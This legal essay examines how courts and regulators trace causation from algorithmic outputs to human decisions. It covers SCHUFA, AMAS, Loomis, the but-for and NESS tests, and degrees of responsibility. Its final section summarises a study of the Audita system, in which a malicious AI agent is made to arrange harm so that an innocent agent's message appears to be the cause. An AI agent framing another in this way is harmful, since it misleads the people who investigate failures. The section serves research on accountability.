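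When the case reached the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) two weeks after *SCHUFA*, nobody disputed that AMS advisers had the final say over each jobseeker's group. Under the CJEU's test, that did not settle the matter, because the automated result could still have decisively guided the advisers. The judges therefore ordered a lower court to reassess the case.

On 1 September 2025 that court, the Federal Administrative Court, found that AMAS did not decide. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the evidence it relied on:

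- advisers interviewed every jobseeker before assessing them, and had training in factors the system ignored, such as motivation, debt and housing;
- they could see why the system had produced a classification and ask a colleague to check it;
- they were allowed, and in some cases obliged, to depart from it, and the software could not overwrite their corrections;
- offices monitored the corrections so that they could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the result.

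This is much more than a signature, but most of it concerns what advisers could do and what AMS had told them to do. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. The court answered that nothing indicated the advisers were doing so. A count of how often advisers had changed a classification would have been better evidence, and the monitoring should have made that count possible. The authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

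AMS could supply all of this evidence itself because it both ran the tool and employed the advisers, whereas a credit agency like SCHUFA would have to collect it from each bank. A regulator started the AMAS case, and could act without waiting for a jobseeker to prove that the system had kept them out of a training course.

### An explanation only after a refusal

The BGH's rule gives applicants no comparable way to act early. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares the presumption to lightning and thunder. When SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows, the court infers that the score caused the refusal. Hubrig welcomes this part of the judgments but objects that applicants gain the right to see how the score was calculated only after the loan has fallen through or the flat has gone to someone else. The right is meant to give people control over their data, but by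 then it serves to limit damage.

The objection is strongest for people who have not been refused. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year cannot find out which habits to change. Others may not apply at all because they expect to fail, so they never acquire the right. Under the GDPR, organisations are also expected to tell people about automated decision-making early on, which is hard to reconcile with a right that begins after the damage.

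Everyone can still ask what data an agency holds about them and have errors corrected, whether or not a bank has refused them. The text also supports the BGH's reading, since the right to an explanation depends on a decision that significantly affects the person. Hubrig's complaint is perhaps better directed at the use of an individual right for oversight. A refused applicant can use the presumption to get an explanation in one case, but it was never likely to help a regulator identify which scoring systems need checking in advance.

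OQ did not face this difficulty in the original *SCHUFA* case, because she had already been refused a loan when she asked for an explanation. On 19 November 2025, almost two years after the CJEU's ruling, the administrative court in Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA had to explain the specific factors and weights behind her score of 85.96%, and that the data protection authority had to make sure it did, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

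Since 20 November 2026, Germany has had a new provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. It is meant to give credit scoring a secure basis in national law, because the CJEU had warned that the old section 31 might not be a valid legal ground for it. LG Bayreuth had held that section 31 was not valid ground, and noted that an earlier bill containing section 37a had failed to pass before the parliamentary term ended.

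This matters more to a credit agency than the rules of proof, because its score may now be lawful even if a court finds that it was decisive. The permission's limits were controversial during drafting. Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, objected in February to a version that banned the use of address data without exception, and said the draft did not provide the promised legal certainty. Before the law was final, PayTechLaw left open whether the approach would satisfy EU law.

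The presumption is still useful despite Section 37a. The BGH held that the right to an explanation does not depend on whether the automated decision was lawful, so an applicant who wants an explanation under the GDPR must still connect the score with a refusal. The BGH found no right in the GDPR to have a score's "significance" explained. German law may offer more on this point, and Pfitzer turns to the new legislation here.

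### Presumptions in two liability directives

Applicants who want compensation rather than an explanation usually have to prove causation as well. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make this easier in claims based on fault, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would not have helped in most cases like those above, because Recital 15 left out harm caused by a human assessment followed by a human act, where the AI system "only provided information or advice" that the person took into account.

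The Commission reasoned that such harm can be traced to a person, so causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI. The BGH started from almost the opposite observation, that the bank's involvement makes the score's influence hard to prove. A claimant could have argued that an officer who signs without reading has made no "human assessment", so the exclusion does not apply, but would then have needed to prove how the officer worked.

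Even without recital 15, Article 4 of the proposal would have let a court presume only that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage. In a credit case, that means showing that the score led to the refusal, the step for which the BGH created its presumption.

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, contains no exclusion for advice. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. Its maker is liable for certain kinds of harm caused by a defect, whether or not anyone was at fault. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Article 10 provides two presumptions about the link:

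- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- If the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that it is likely, the court presumes it.

The defendant can rebut both presumptions. Suppose a defect causes hospital software to wrongly rate a patient as low-risk, a nurse apparently relies on the rating and does not call a doctor, and the patient dies. The family could try to use either presumption against the software's maker. Under Article 13, the nurse's mistake would not reduce the maker's liability to the family if the defect also caused the death. But the maker might still contest causation by showing that the nurse never looked at the rating.

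The second presumption requires more proof than the BGH does, since the family must show that the link is likely, while a refused borrower only has to show the sequence of events. The remedy is also much larger, compensation instead of an explanation, which may justify the difference. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so a refused borrower could not use it to recover the cost of losing a loan.

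## The but-for test

A court that presumes a causal link still needs to define one. In negligence, criminal and discrimination law, courts usually use the but-for test, under which one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. An advisory output is then a cause of a refusal if the final decision-maker would have decided differently without it. The CJEU did not make this part of its test in *SCHUFA*.

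### Heroin, baseball and the red light

The US Supreme Court stated the test clearly in a criminal case, *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka died after a binge on heroin bought from Marcus Burrage, along with oxycodone and other drugs. Burrage faced a minimum of twenty years in prison if the death "results from" the heroin. Two medical experts thought the heroin had contributed, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction on that count.

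The Court began by distinguishing actual cause from legal cause, citing *Causation in the Law* (1959) by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. It held that actual cause ordinarily means but-for cause. A but-for cause need not act alone. Poison given to a man with several serious diseases is a but-for cause of his death if he would have survived without it. A home run in the first inning causes a 1–0 win, but nobody would say it caused a 5–2 win.

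Discrimination law uses the same test. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered employers who had dismissed workers for being gay or transgender. Federal law prohibits dismissal "because of" sex. The Court explained that the test changes one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. If an employer dismisses a man for being attracted to men but would have kept a woman who was attracted to men, his sex is a but-for cause of the dismissal. His attraction to men is also a but-for cause, but the employer cannot avoid liability by pointing to a second cause. The Court compared this to a collision that happens both because one driver runs a red light and because the other fails to signal a turn.

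Since 1991 an employee has also been able to win without the but-for test, by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", sometimes even if the employer would have made the same choice anyway. Moore (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, describes but-for as by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American tort and criminal law, but adds that judges modify or abandon it when they find its results absurd.

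### What replaces the output

Let *s* be the output the officer received, *x* the rest of the information available about the applicant, and *D*(*s*, *x*) the officer's decision. The output is a but-for cause of the decision if

*D*(*s*, *x*) ≠ *D*(*s*₀, *x*),

where *s*₀ is whatever takes the output's place in the imagined case. Lawyers call this the baseline, and the test does not supply it. Moore gives the example of someone who destroys a life preserver on a boat, after which a sailor drowns for want of one. We know that we have to remove the act of destruction, but we could replace it with an intact life preserver or with one that heavy seas destroyed anyway.

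An AI output can be compared with at least three baselines: no output, the opposite output, and the correct output. Suppose a woman asks for a loan of €10,000 from a lender whose software grades applicants from A to E. The software mixes up her record with someone else's and gives her an E, so the officer refuses. Without a grade, the officer would have looked at her salary and offered her €4,000, not knowing that she had missed payments in the past. With the opposite grade, an A, she would have received the full amount, as every applicant with an A does. Her correct grade is a D because of the missed payments, and she would still have been refused, because the officer refuses everyone with a D or an E.

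| Baseline | What she would have got | Was the E a but-for cause of the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| No output | €4,000 | Yes, and it cost her €4,000 |
| Opposite output (A) | €10,000 | Yes, and it cost her €10,000 |
| Correct output (D) | Nothing | No |

If the woman sues, the court should choose the baseline by asking what the defendant did wrong. Honoré, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2005 entry, points out that only the unlawful aspect of conduct counts. If a motorist driving a Mercedes through a town at sixty miles an hour hits someone, that aspect is the speed, not the make of car. If the vendor's fault was to mix up two people's debts, the court should imagine the software running without the mix-up, which gives the correct-output baseline and no compensation for the lost loan. If the lender had no legal ground for using the software at all, the court should imagine the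 decision without the software, and on that baseline she lost €4,000. Because nobody owed her an A, the opposite-output baseline does not correspond to any wrong.

Taking the software away can also change how the officer works. Without a grade, the officer might ask for payslips or spend an hour on the file instead of a minute. The test therefore has to hold the available information fixed but let the amount the officer reads vary.

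### A dispute about the baseline

In *Safeco Insurance Company of America v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court had to choose a baseline for a credit score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a company to notify a consumer when it takes an adverse action "based in whole or in part on" a credit report. The insurer GEICO had used Ajene Edo's credit score to price his car insurance, charged him more than its best rate, and sent no notice.

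The Court read "based on" as requiring but-for causation, so the outcome depended on which rate Edo's was compared with. Edo wanted it compared with the rate for the best possible score. GEICO compared it with the rate for a "neutral" score, calculated without his credit history, and the two rates were the same. The Court sided with GEICO. Few people get the best rate, so Edo's baseline would have required notices to most new customers, who would have come to treat them as junk mail.

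The US government objected that some people deserve a much better score than neutral. If an error lowers such a person's score to neutral, it costs them money, and they never receive the notice that might have led them to discover it. The Court admitted this but did not know how often it would happen. The gap seems serious for a rule meant to prompt people to challenge their credit reports. Using the person's correct score as the baseline would close it in principle, but an insurer can't do that when it sends its notices, because it doesn't yet know which reports contain errors.

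Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, rejected the but-for reading. He thought a company's real conduct mattered more than a guess about how it would have acted without the report. He also noted that companies choose their own neutral scores and can set them so low that few customers fall below them. A lender that has to say what it would have done without its software has similar control over the baseline, because most of the evidence for it comes from the lender.

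### Two lenders with the same refusal rate

Suppose that at each of two lenders, A and B, the software marks 200 applicants "refuse" and the officer refuses 190 of them. The baseline is what the officer would have decided without the software. Assume that both officers would have approved the other ten applicants either way.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked applicants refused | 190 | 190 |
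| Of these, refused even without the software | 180 | 60 |
| Refused only because of the mark | 10 (5%) | 130 (68%) |

Both lenders refuse marked applicants "in almost all cases", so the refusal rate that mattered in *SCHUFA* cannot distinguish them. Under the but-for test, the software hardly matters at lender A but is responsible for most of the refusals at lender B. Lender B's software isn't necessarily worse, because the test measures whether the output made a difference, not whether the output was good. The 130 extra people it kept from borrowing might have defaulted, and the officer might have been too generous.

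The middle row is the hardest to fill in because it requires an estimate of what officers would do without the marks. Even with a perfect estimate, a court would struggle to apply it to one person. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that causation is more likely than not. If the court knew only the totals, every refused applicant at lender B would have a 68% chance of having lost a loan because of the mark, so all 190 would win, including the 60 whom the officer would have refused anyway. At lender A, the ten applicants who were refused because of the mark would lose their cases along with the other 180. The court would need evidence from the individual file, such as a note of what the officer looked at.

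Moore describes a version of the test that some courts in effect use when proof is this difficult. An act meets this version if the harm would not have been as likely without it. The mark raised an applicant's chance of refusal from 90% to 95% at lender A and from 30% to 95% at lender B. This version treats everyone with a mark at the same lender alike, which is fairer when nobody can tell them apart, but it makes the harm a lost chance of a loan rather than a lost loan.

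### Blind agreement

Now suppose lender A's officer signed all 190 refusals without opening a file. In 180 of these cases the officer would have refused the applicant after reading the file, so the mark was not a but-for cause. The vendor could truthfully tell those 180 people that its software made no difference to the outcome, even though nobody had looked at their applications. Oddly, the test also implies that the more closely the software imitates the officer, the fewer decisions it causes. A perfect imitation would cause none, even if the officer never read a file.

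Overdetermination is a much older problem than AI. Honoré gives the example of two huntsmen who independently shoot and kill someone at the same moment. Each can say the victim would have died anyway, so the but-for test clears both, a result almost nobody accepts. The Supreme Court left such cases open in *Burrage* because no expert thought the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

Lender A's office is strictly a case of pre-emption. The information in the files would have been enough for a refusal, but the officer never opened them, so only the mark had any effect. The mark fails the but-for test, as does a fire that burns down a house shortly before a second fire arrives, but judges still treat the first fire as a cause.

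One possible repair is to describe the result more precisely. If the officer had read the file, the refusal would have gone out on Thursday instead of Tuesday, so the mark was necessary for the refusal the applicant actually received. Moore objects that if we describe results finely enough, everything becomes a cause of everything else. The officer's lunch break, for example, would count as a cause of the refusal because it also affected when the letter went out. Under the better-known repair, the NESS test, the mark counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the refusal.

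The but-for test is hard to apply to advice even when the person who receives it is conscientious. As Honoré notes, people often decide for several reasons, and we sometimes can't be sure that removing one would have changed the decision. We may know only that the reasons together were enough.

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the but-for test. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. When Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said it would have been the same without the scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, holding that the scores were "not determinative"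 because the judge had explained that other independent factors supported the scores.

The judge may well have been right that the sentence would have been the same without the score. But the judge, whose decision Loomis was attacking, was the only witness to what would have happened, and it is hard to imagine what could have contradicted that testimony. A concurring opinion in *Loomis* said that judges may consider a COMPAS score but not rely on it, because relying on something means depending on it. If dependence means but-for causation, a judge can cite the score as a reason, later say the sentence would have been the same without it, and count as never having relied on it.

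### The signature is a but-for cause too

No refusal takes effect until the officer signs it, so the signature is a but-for cause of all 190 refusals at both lenders. At lender B, the mark is also a but-for cause of 130 of them. As with the red light and the missing turn signal, the result depended on both, and the test does not rank them. This is enough to defeat a vendor's argument that its score cannot have been a cause because a person signed, but not to determine whether the software or the officer made the decision in those 130 cases.

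For the other refusals, 180 at lender A and 60 at lender B, the signature passes the test and the mark fails it. If the officers signed without reading, the test counts the officer but not the mark as a cause, even though the officer did nothing except sign.

Changing the baseline helps a little. We can imagine that the officer read the file carefully before signing, instead of imagining that there was no signature. If "without the software" in the table means a careful reading, the failure to read made no difference to 180 of the refusals at lender A, but was a but-for cause of 130 at lender B. Those 130 people were refused loans because the software marked them and the officer didn't check. If the marks were wrong, a court could reasonably blame both firms for those refusals.

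Choosing between two but-for causes requires the concept of legal cause. Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law* that Hart and Honoré's theory divides the factors necessary for a result into those that count as causes for legal responsibility and those that do not. According to Summers in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, the theory's two main principles for making this division are abnormality and choice. But an officer's choice to refuse someone because of the software's output does not break the causal chain from the vendor under Moore's account. Moore lists several conditions that a later act must meet to break the chain, including that the later person acts independently of any motive the earlier one supplied.

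### From the protected trait to the algorithm

In discrimination cases, courts traditionally apply the but-for test by changing a personal trait, for example by asking whether a woman would have got the loan if she had been a man. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, argue that in AI cases the question is becoming whether a person who based a decision on an AI output would have made the same decision without the AI. One practical advantage of the new question is that it can be answered without access to the software's inner workings. In *Pickett*, a case about DNA-matching software, experts testified that reverse-engineering the program would take up to eight and a half years.

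Citing *Loomis* as evidence of the shift seems generous, because the trial judge volunteered the comparison while defending the sentence, and the appeal was about due process. The new question is probably better treated as a proposal than as settled law.

The proposal comes with a way of measuring the algorithm's effect. The total effect of a trait *A* on an outcome *Y* is

*TE*(*Y*) = *P*(*Y* | do(*A* = 1)) − *P*(*Y* | do(*A* = 0)),

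where "do" means setting the trait by intervention and letting everything that depends on it change as well. An auditor calculates this once for past human decisions and once for the algorithm's predictions, and subtracts the first from the second. In a simulated hiring example, being politically liberal raised a candidate's chance of being hired by 2.65 percentage points under the human decisions. Under an algorithm that relied mainly on where candidates lived, it lowered the chance by 8.42 points. The algorithm had therefore moved the effect by about 11 points against liberals.

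This measure doesn't suit advisory outputs because it compares human decisions made without the algorithm to the algorithm's own predictions, while an applicant receives the decision that a person makes after seeing the prediction. An auditor could fix this by replacing the predictions with those final decisions. A deeper limitation is that the measure applies to groups, so it can't show whether a particular applicant would have got the job without the algorithm. It also has a version of the overdetermination problem, because the difference is zero if an algorithm exactly reproduces a company's old bias. Binkyte and colleagues call this a "match" and suggest that the source of the discrimination may then lie in the institution's practices. That is a fair account of where the bias came from, but the algorithm is still applying it to new people.

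### What the test gets right

Despite these problems, the but-for test is clearer than the obvious alternative, which is to count any contributing cause. The government argued for that alternative in *Burrage*, but also said that some contributions were too small to count, and could not say how small. The US Supreme Court asked whether making a death 50% more likely would be enough, or 15%, or 5%, and concluded that lower courts would have to guess. A but-for test has no such threshold. However, the test is much less clear if the parties can argue about the baseline, as they did in *Safeco*, so a legislature that adopts it for AI outputs should specify the baseline.

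The test also reflects what the affected person lost. If the lender would have refused an applicant anyway, compensating her for the loan would leave her better off than if the software had never existed. The court in Bayreuth reasoned this way when it awarded a claimant money for her sense of powerlessness but nothing for the loans. This reasoning applies much less well to explanations, because OQ could use an explanation whether or not the bank would have lent to her.

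A regulator could use the test before any harm occurs by running a trial and counting how many decisions the software changes. With no software as the baseline, lender A would score 5% and probably attract little attention. But if lender A's officer signs without reading, a fault that appears in the software next month will directly affect who is refused. The trial would miss this danger because the software and the officer happen to agree at present. Reversing the marks in the trial would expose it. A careful officer would still refuse most of the 190 applicants, while one who follows the marks would approve them all. The opposite output is probably the most informative of the three baselines for oversight, though it is a poor one for compensation.

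## The NESS test

Under the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, a factor is a cause if it is necessary for some group of factors to be enough for the result, even if another group would also have been enough. At lender A, the officer signed 190 refusals without opening a file. The software's mark was a but-for cause of only ten of them, but under the NESS test it was a cause of all 190.

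### From Hart and Honoré to Wright

Hart and Honoré had already developed a largely identical test, according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*. The philosopher J. L. Mackie then gave the idea a more exact form in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). His example is a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. These three conditions were sufficient together, but the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an *i*nsufficient but *n*ecessary part of a condition that is itself *u*nnecessary but *s*ufficient.

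Mackie thought that people who say the short circuit caused the fire usually also mean that no other sufficient condition was present. If a stove had overturned at the same moment and would have burned the house down by itself, their claim would be false. Mackie's basic account therefore has the same trouble with overdetermination as the but-for test.

The legal scholar Richard Wright omitted this requirement from the NESS test, which he presented in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). In a later restatement, which Beckers (2020) quotes in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Wright counts a condition as a cause exactly when it belongs to some set of "existing antecedent conditions" that was sufficient for the result, and is necessary within that set because the other members would not have been sufficient without it. "Existing" means that the set may contain only facts of the actual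 case. The set is sufficient if its members together bring about the result whatever else is true.

Wright calls this "weak necessity" and the but-for kind "strong necessity." Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, trace the test to John Stuart Mill's view that a claim about what caused a particular event relies on a general law that covers it. The test is well regarded among legal scholars. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, described Wright's work as the most successful and influential in recent years on actual causation.

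### Three negatives

Suppose a loan officer refuses an application when at least two of three negatives are present: a low score from an AI tool, unstable income, and missing documents. Then

refusal = (low score and unstable income) or (low score and missing documents) or (unstable income and missing documents).

One applicant has all three. With a better score she would still have been refused because of her income and documents, so the low score is not a but-for cause. The same reasoning rules out her income and her documents. Under the but-for test, then, nothing the officer held against her caused her refusal.

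Her low score and unstable income were both present, and together they were sufficient under the officer's rule, whatever the state of her documents. Unstable income alone would not have been sufficient, so the low score is a NESS cause. The unstable income and the missing documents are also NESS causes, because each forms a sufficient set with the low score.

A factor has to be necessary in only one sufficient set. The score can therefore pass the test even though, as the vendor might point out, it is unnecessary in the set of all three negatives, where the other two are enough.

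The test still excludes some outputs. If an applicant with a good score, unstable income and missing documents is refused, the score did not contribute to the refusal. A low score also fails the test if the officer never takes scores into account, since any sufficient set that includes it would still be sufficient without it. Two officers can therefore refuse exactly the same people even though the score is a cause of the refusals in only one office.

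### A file closed before anyone reads it

Suppose instead that the lender's software closes a file and sends a refusal as soon as the score falls below a cut-off. An applicant again has all three negatives. The officer would have refused her because of her income and documents but never sees the file, so this is a case of pre-emption. The low score passes the NESS test because, under the closing rule, it is enough by itself to produce a refusal.

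It is harder to explain why her income and documents are not also causes. One way or another, this lender will refuse anyone with unstable income and missing documents, so the two together look sufficient. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, makes this objection using one of Wright's own examples. Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright's answer was that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela had been alive when it took effect. Halpern agrees that this matters, but does not see how it follows from the word "sufficient", since once Pamela has drunk the tea she will die, either from the poison or from something else before it takes effect.

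Wright's later work distinguishes two kinds of sufficiency. A set of conditions is *lawfully* sufficient if the result follows from it logically, and *causally* sufficient only if the result follows through causal laws whose conditions were all met. Income and documents guaranteed a refusal but did not produce this one, because they lead to a refusal through the officer's judgement only if the officer reads the file, and the officer never read it.

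Beckers makes this precise with structural equations, which show how each fact depends on others. For the lender, they are:

- file closed = low score
- officer refuses = unstable income and missing documents and file not closed
- refusal = file closed or officer refuses

A factor is a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from it to the result. The low score closes the file, which produces the refusal. Income and documents could have contributed only through a refusal by the officer, which did not occur.

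The test also has a flaw, which can be seen in the equations. Suppose the next applicant has a good score, unstable income and missing documents. Her good score keeps the file open, and the officer reads the file and refuses her. An unbroken chain connects the good score to the refusal, so the good score is a NESS cause of the refusal. Beckers finds the same result in a standard rock-throwing example and calls it unacceptable.

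Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition fixes this problem. It counts a factor as a cause if the factor is a NESS cause of the result along some path, and a different value of the factor would not also have caused the result along that path or part of it. The low score led to a refusal through the closed file alone. A good score would have led to one only with an extra step, the officer's refusal, so the low score made a difference to how the refusal came about and counts as a cause. A good score does not count, because its path runs through the state of the file and then the officer, and a low score would have led to a refusal through the state of the file alone. This seems right for AI tools, since a vendor whose score only kept an applicant in the running has not decided against her.

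### Almost every input qualifies

A common objection to the NESS test is that it counts too many things as causes. When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant's request and the lender's electricity supply are both NESS causes of the refusal. Even a trivial input can qualify. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with at least 100 risk points, and an applicant has 150, one of which is for a recent change of address. If some of her other factors add up to exactly 99, the change of address completes a sufficient set and so counts as a cause, even though she would have been refused without it.

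The answer can also depend on how finely one divides the facts. Halpern discusses a case from Wright in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. If the first defendant could discharge only 15 units or none, the second discharge is not a cause, because it is not necessary to any sufficient set. But if the first discharge can be divided, 4 of its units and the other defendant's 13 form a sufficient set in which the 13 are necessary. A "refuse" mark is indivisible, like the all-or-nothing discharge, while risk points can be split. A vendor that switches from points to marks could therefore change which other factors count as causes, even if every refusal stays the same.

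Wright's reply relies on the distinction between factual and legal cause. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright 2021) separates natural causation from the later questions of legal responsibility and liability, where the electricity supplier can be excused.

The NESS test works for a court, which has a particular defendant and other rules for excusing people. It is less helpful to a regulator deciding which AI systems need safeguards. An advisory output belongs to some sufficient set as soon as a lender gives it any real weight, so a NESS trigger for oversight would cover nearly every advisory tool in use. The rival remedy, the substantial factor test, can exclude small contributions.

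### Degrees of responsibility

The NESS test also does not rank causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that can. They built it on a different definition of causation, by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but it applies easily to the loan example. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the result depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the outcome, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

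For the applicant with three negatives, the refusal would have depended on her score if her documents had been complete. Only one change is needed, so *k* = 1 and the degree is 1/2. If the low score is one of exactly two negatives, no change is needed, so *k* = 0 and the degree is 1.

| Negatives present | Refused? | Low score a but-for cause? | Low score a NESS cause? | Degree of responsibility |
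|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Yes | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| Low score and one other | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Income and documents only | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Low score only | No | – | – | – |

The measure distinguishes between applicants better than between the causes of one refusal. In the first row, all three negatives have a degree of 1/2, so the score ranks no higher than a missing payslip. The degrees add up to 1½, so a court could not use them directly as shares of the damages. Halpern admits a related problem with voters who control blocks of votes. If voters can split their blocks, someone with a single vote can have a degree of 1/2 beside someone with 1,000. Weighting the factors would help, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and the vendor and the lender would choose different ones.

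In the case of the closed file, the degree of responsibility depends on which hypothetical cases the model allows. If we remove the low score but still assume that the officer never refused her, there is no refusal, and the degree is 1. If that combination is too unrealistic, because the officer would have refused her after reading the file, we also have to change her income or documents, and the degree is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern let whoever builds the model decide which cases to allow.

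They also define a degree of *blame*, the average degree of responsibility over all the situations that someone considered possible before acting. This may be the most useful part for oversight. Suppose a vendor knows that a client uses the two-of-three rule. Of the applicants with low scores, 40% have no other negative, 40% have one and 20% have both. The vendor's degree of blame for sending a low score is then

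0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.5.

The vendor's degree of blame would be zero for a client that ignores scores. A regulator could calculate this before anyone is refused, but would need to know how clients use the scores. That information was hard to get in SCHUFA's case because SCHUFA was an outside agency. Chockler and Halpern note that lawyers may care about what someone *should* have known instead of what they knew. By that standard, a vendor could not lower its degree of blame by never asking clients how they use its scores.

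### Twenty people and a bus

Courts have accepted, at least in some settings, that a cause need not be a but-for cause. The UK Supreme Court did so in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a test case against eight insurers about business losses during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some policies covered losses that followed from cases of disease within a certain distance of the business. The insurers argued that local cases had made no difference, because the government would have closed businesses anyway in response to cases elsewhere.

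The Court rejected this. It borrowed an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, summarised in *The law of causation*, in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen would have been enough. Nobody's push was necessary, so on the but-for test nobody caused the fall. *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd* held that an insured event can be a cause in combination with many similar uninsured ones, even if it was "neither necessary nor sufficient" by itself.

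This fits the NESS test, since each push is a necessary part of a group of thirteen. Seven people would have to stop before any one push became decisive, so each person's degree of responsibility is 1/8. The same would be true if a lender bought scores from twenty agencies and refused everyone with at least thirteen low ones. An applicant with twenty low scores could not show that any one agency had changed the outcome, although all of them had contributed.

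The Court did not reduce payouts in proportion to those degrees. Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court's Application of Causation Principles Has Wide Implications* (2021) explains that insurers could not cut a payment by arguing that uninsured effects of the same underlying event would have reduced revenue anyway.

The ruling is hard to apply directly to AI vendors. The judges treated causation as a question about what the policies meant, and Clifford Chance limits the point to insurance. Unlike an insurer, which has promised to pay for certain losses, a credit agency has promised a refused borrower nothing. Still, the ruling makes it harder for a vendor to argue that a cause must, by definition, be a but-for cause. Wright also reports that courts increasingly accept the NESS analysis once they learn of it.

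### When the officer has no rule

The loan example works because the officer follows a rule. Without one, it is hard to say which sets of conditions are sufficient. In the first version of the lender's case, the officer made exceptions for ten applicants who telephoned, so the mark was enough for a refusal only if the applicant did not telephone. There may be other exceptions that nobody has come across yet. Halpern raises the same difficulty about the poisoned tea. Pamela must not be immune to the poison, nobody must give her an antidote, and it is unclear where the list should stop. He also objects that Wright never defines a causal law or says when one is relevant.

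*Loomis* is a hard case for the NESS test. The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the COMPAS scores, which answers the but-for test but not the NESS test. If the judge gave the scores real weight, they may have been a necessary part of a set of reasons that was enough for prison. But judges do not sentence by formula, so nobody can list those sets, and even the judge may not know them.

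One reply is to write down a model of how the decision-maker works and argue about whether it is accurate. Halpern sees an advantage in structural equations because two people can agree on the definition of a cause and still disagree about the model, which is usually what lawyers dispute. Past decisions would give a court some evidence for one model over another. An officer who signs whatever the software recommends is easier to model than one who thinks about each file. The test is therefore easiest to apply when the officer contributed least, which is also when an applicant has the most reason to complain about the software.

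### Running the decision again

With software, people can at least test a model by running it again. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system that does this when a group of AI agents causes an accident or fails at a task. Each message between agents includes its sender's signature, references to the messages it is based on, and its intended effect. The system seals the messages in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

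After a failure, Audita first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, which handles pre-emption. It then searches for the smallest groups of remaining commands whose removal would have prevented the outcome, and gives each command a degree of responsibility. Finally, it reruns the incident without each group to confirm the result. Du and Chen prove that this procedure identifies exactly the NESS causes when adding a factor can never prevent the outcome. The two-of-three rule meets this condition. Removing any two of the three negatives would have prevented the refusal, so each group has two members and each negative has a responsibility of 1/2.

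Audita finds an agent culpable only if it also broke a duty that someone had registered for it. In one experiment, a team of language models solved school mathematics problems, with three solvers and an aggregator that combined their answers. Du and Chen measured how far each method's degrees of responsibility were from the correct ones. A language model asked to name the culprit had an error of 0.589, and Audita had 0.159. Without the duties, Audita's error was 0.408, no better than that of a simpler method that changes one step at a time, much like the but-for test, so the more refined account of causation had not improved the result by itself.

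Audita made no errors on simulated robot accidents whose structures were based on 42 public accident reports. In 300 accidents without a culprit, it named nobody, while the language models always blamed someone. The correct answers in both experiments come from Chockler and Halpern's measure, so the results are good evidence that Audita calculates the measure accurately, but not that courts should adopt it.

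Du and Chen also tested attacks by a malicious agent. In one, the agent caused harm only if an innocent agent sent its usual message, which made that message a but-for cause of the harm. Across 600 incidents, the attacks always gave the innocent agent full causal responsibility, but Audita never classified it as culpable. These results make Wright's separation of causation from legal responsibility look sensible.

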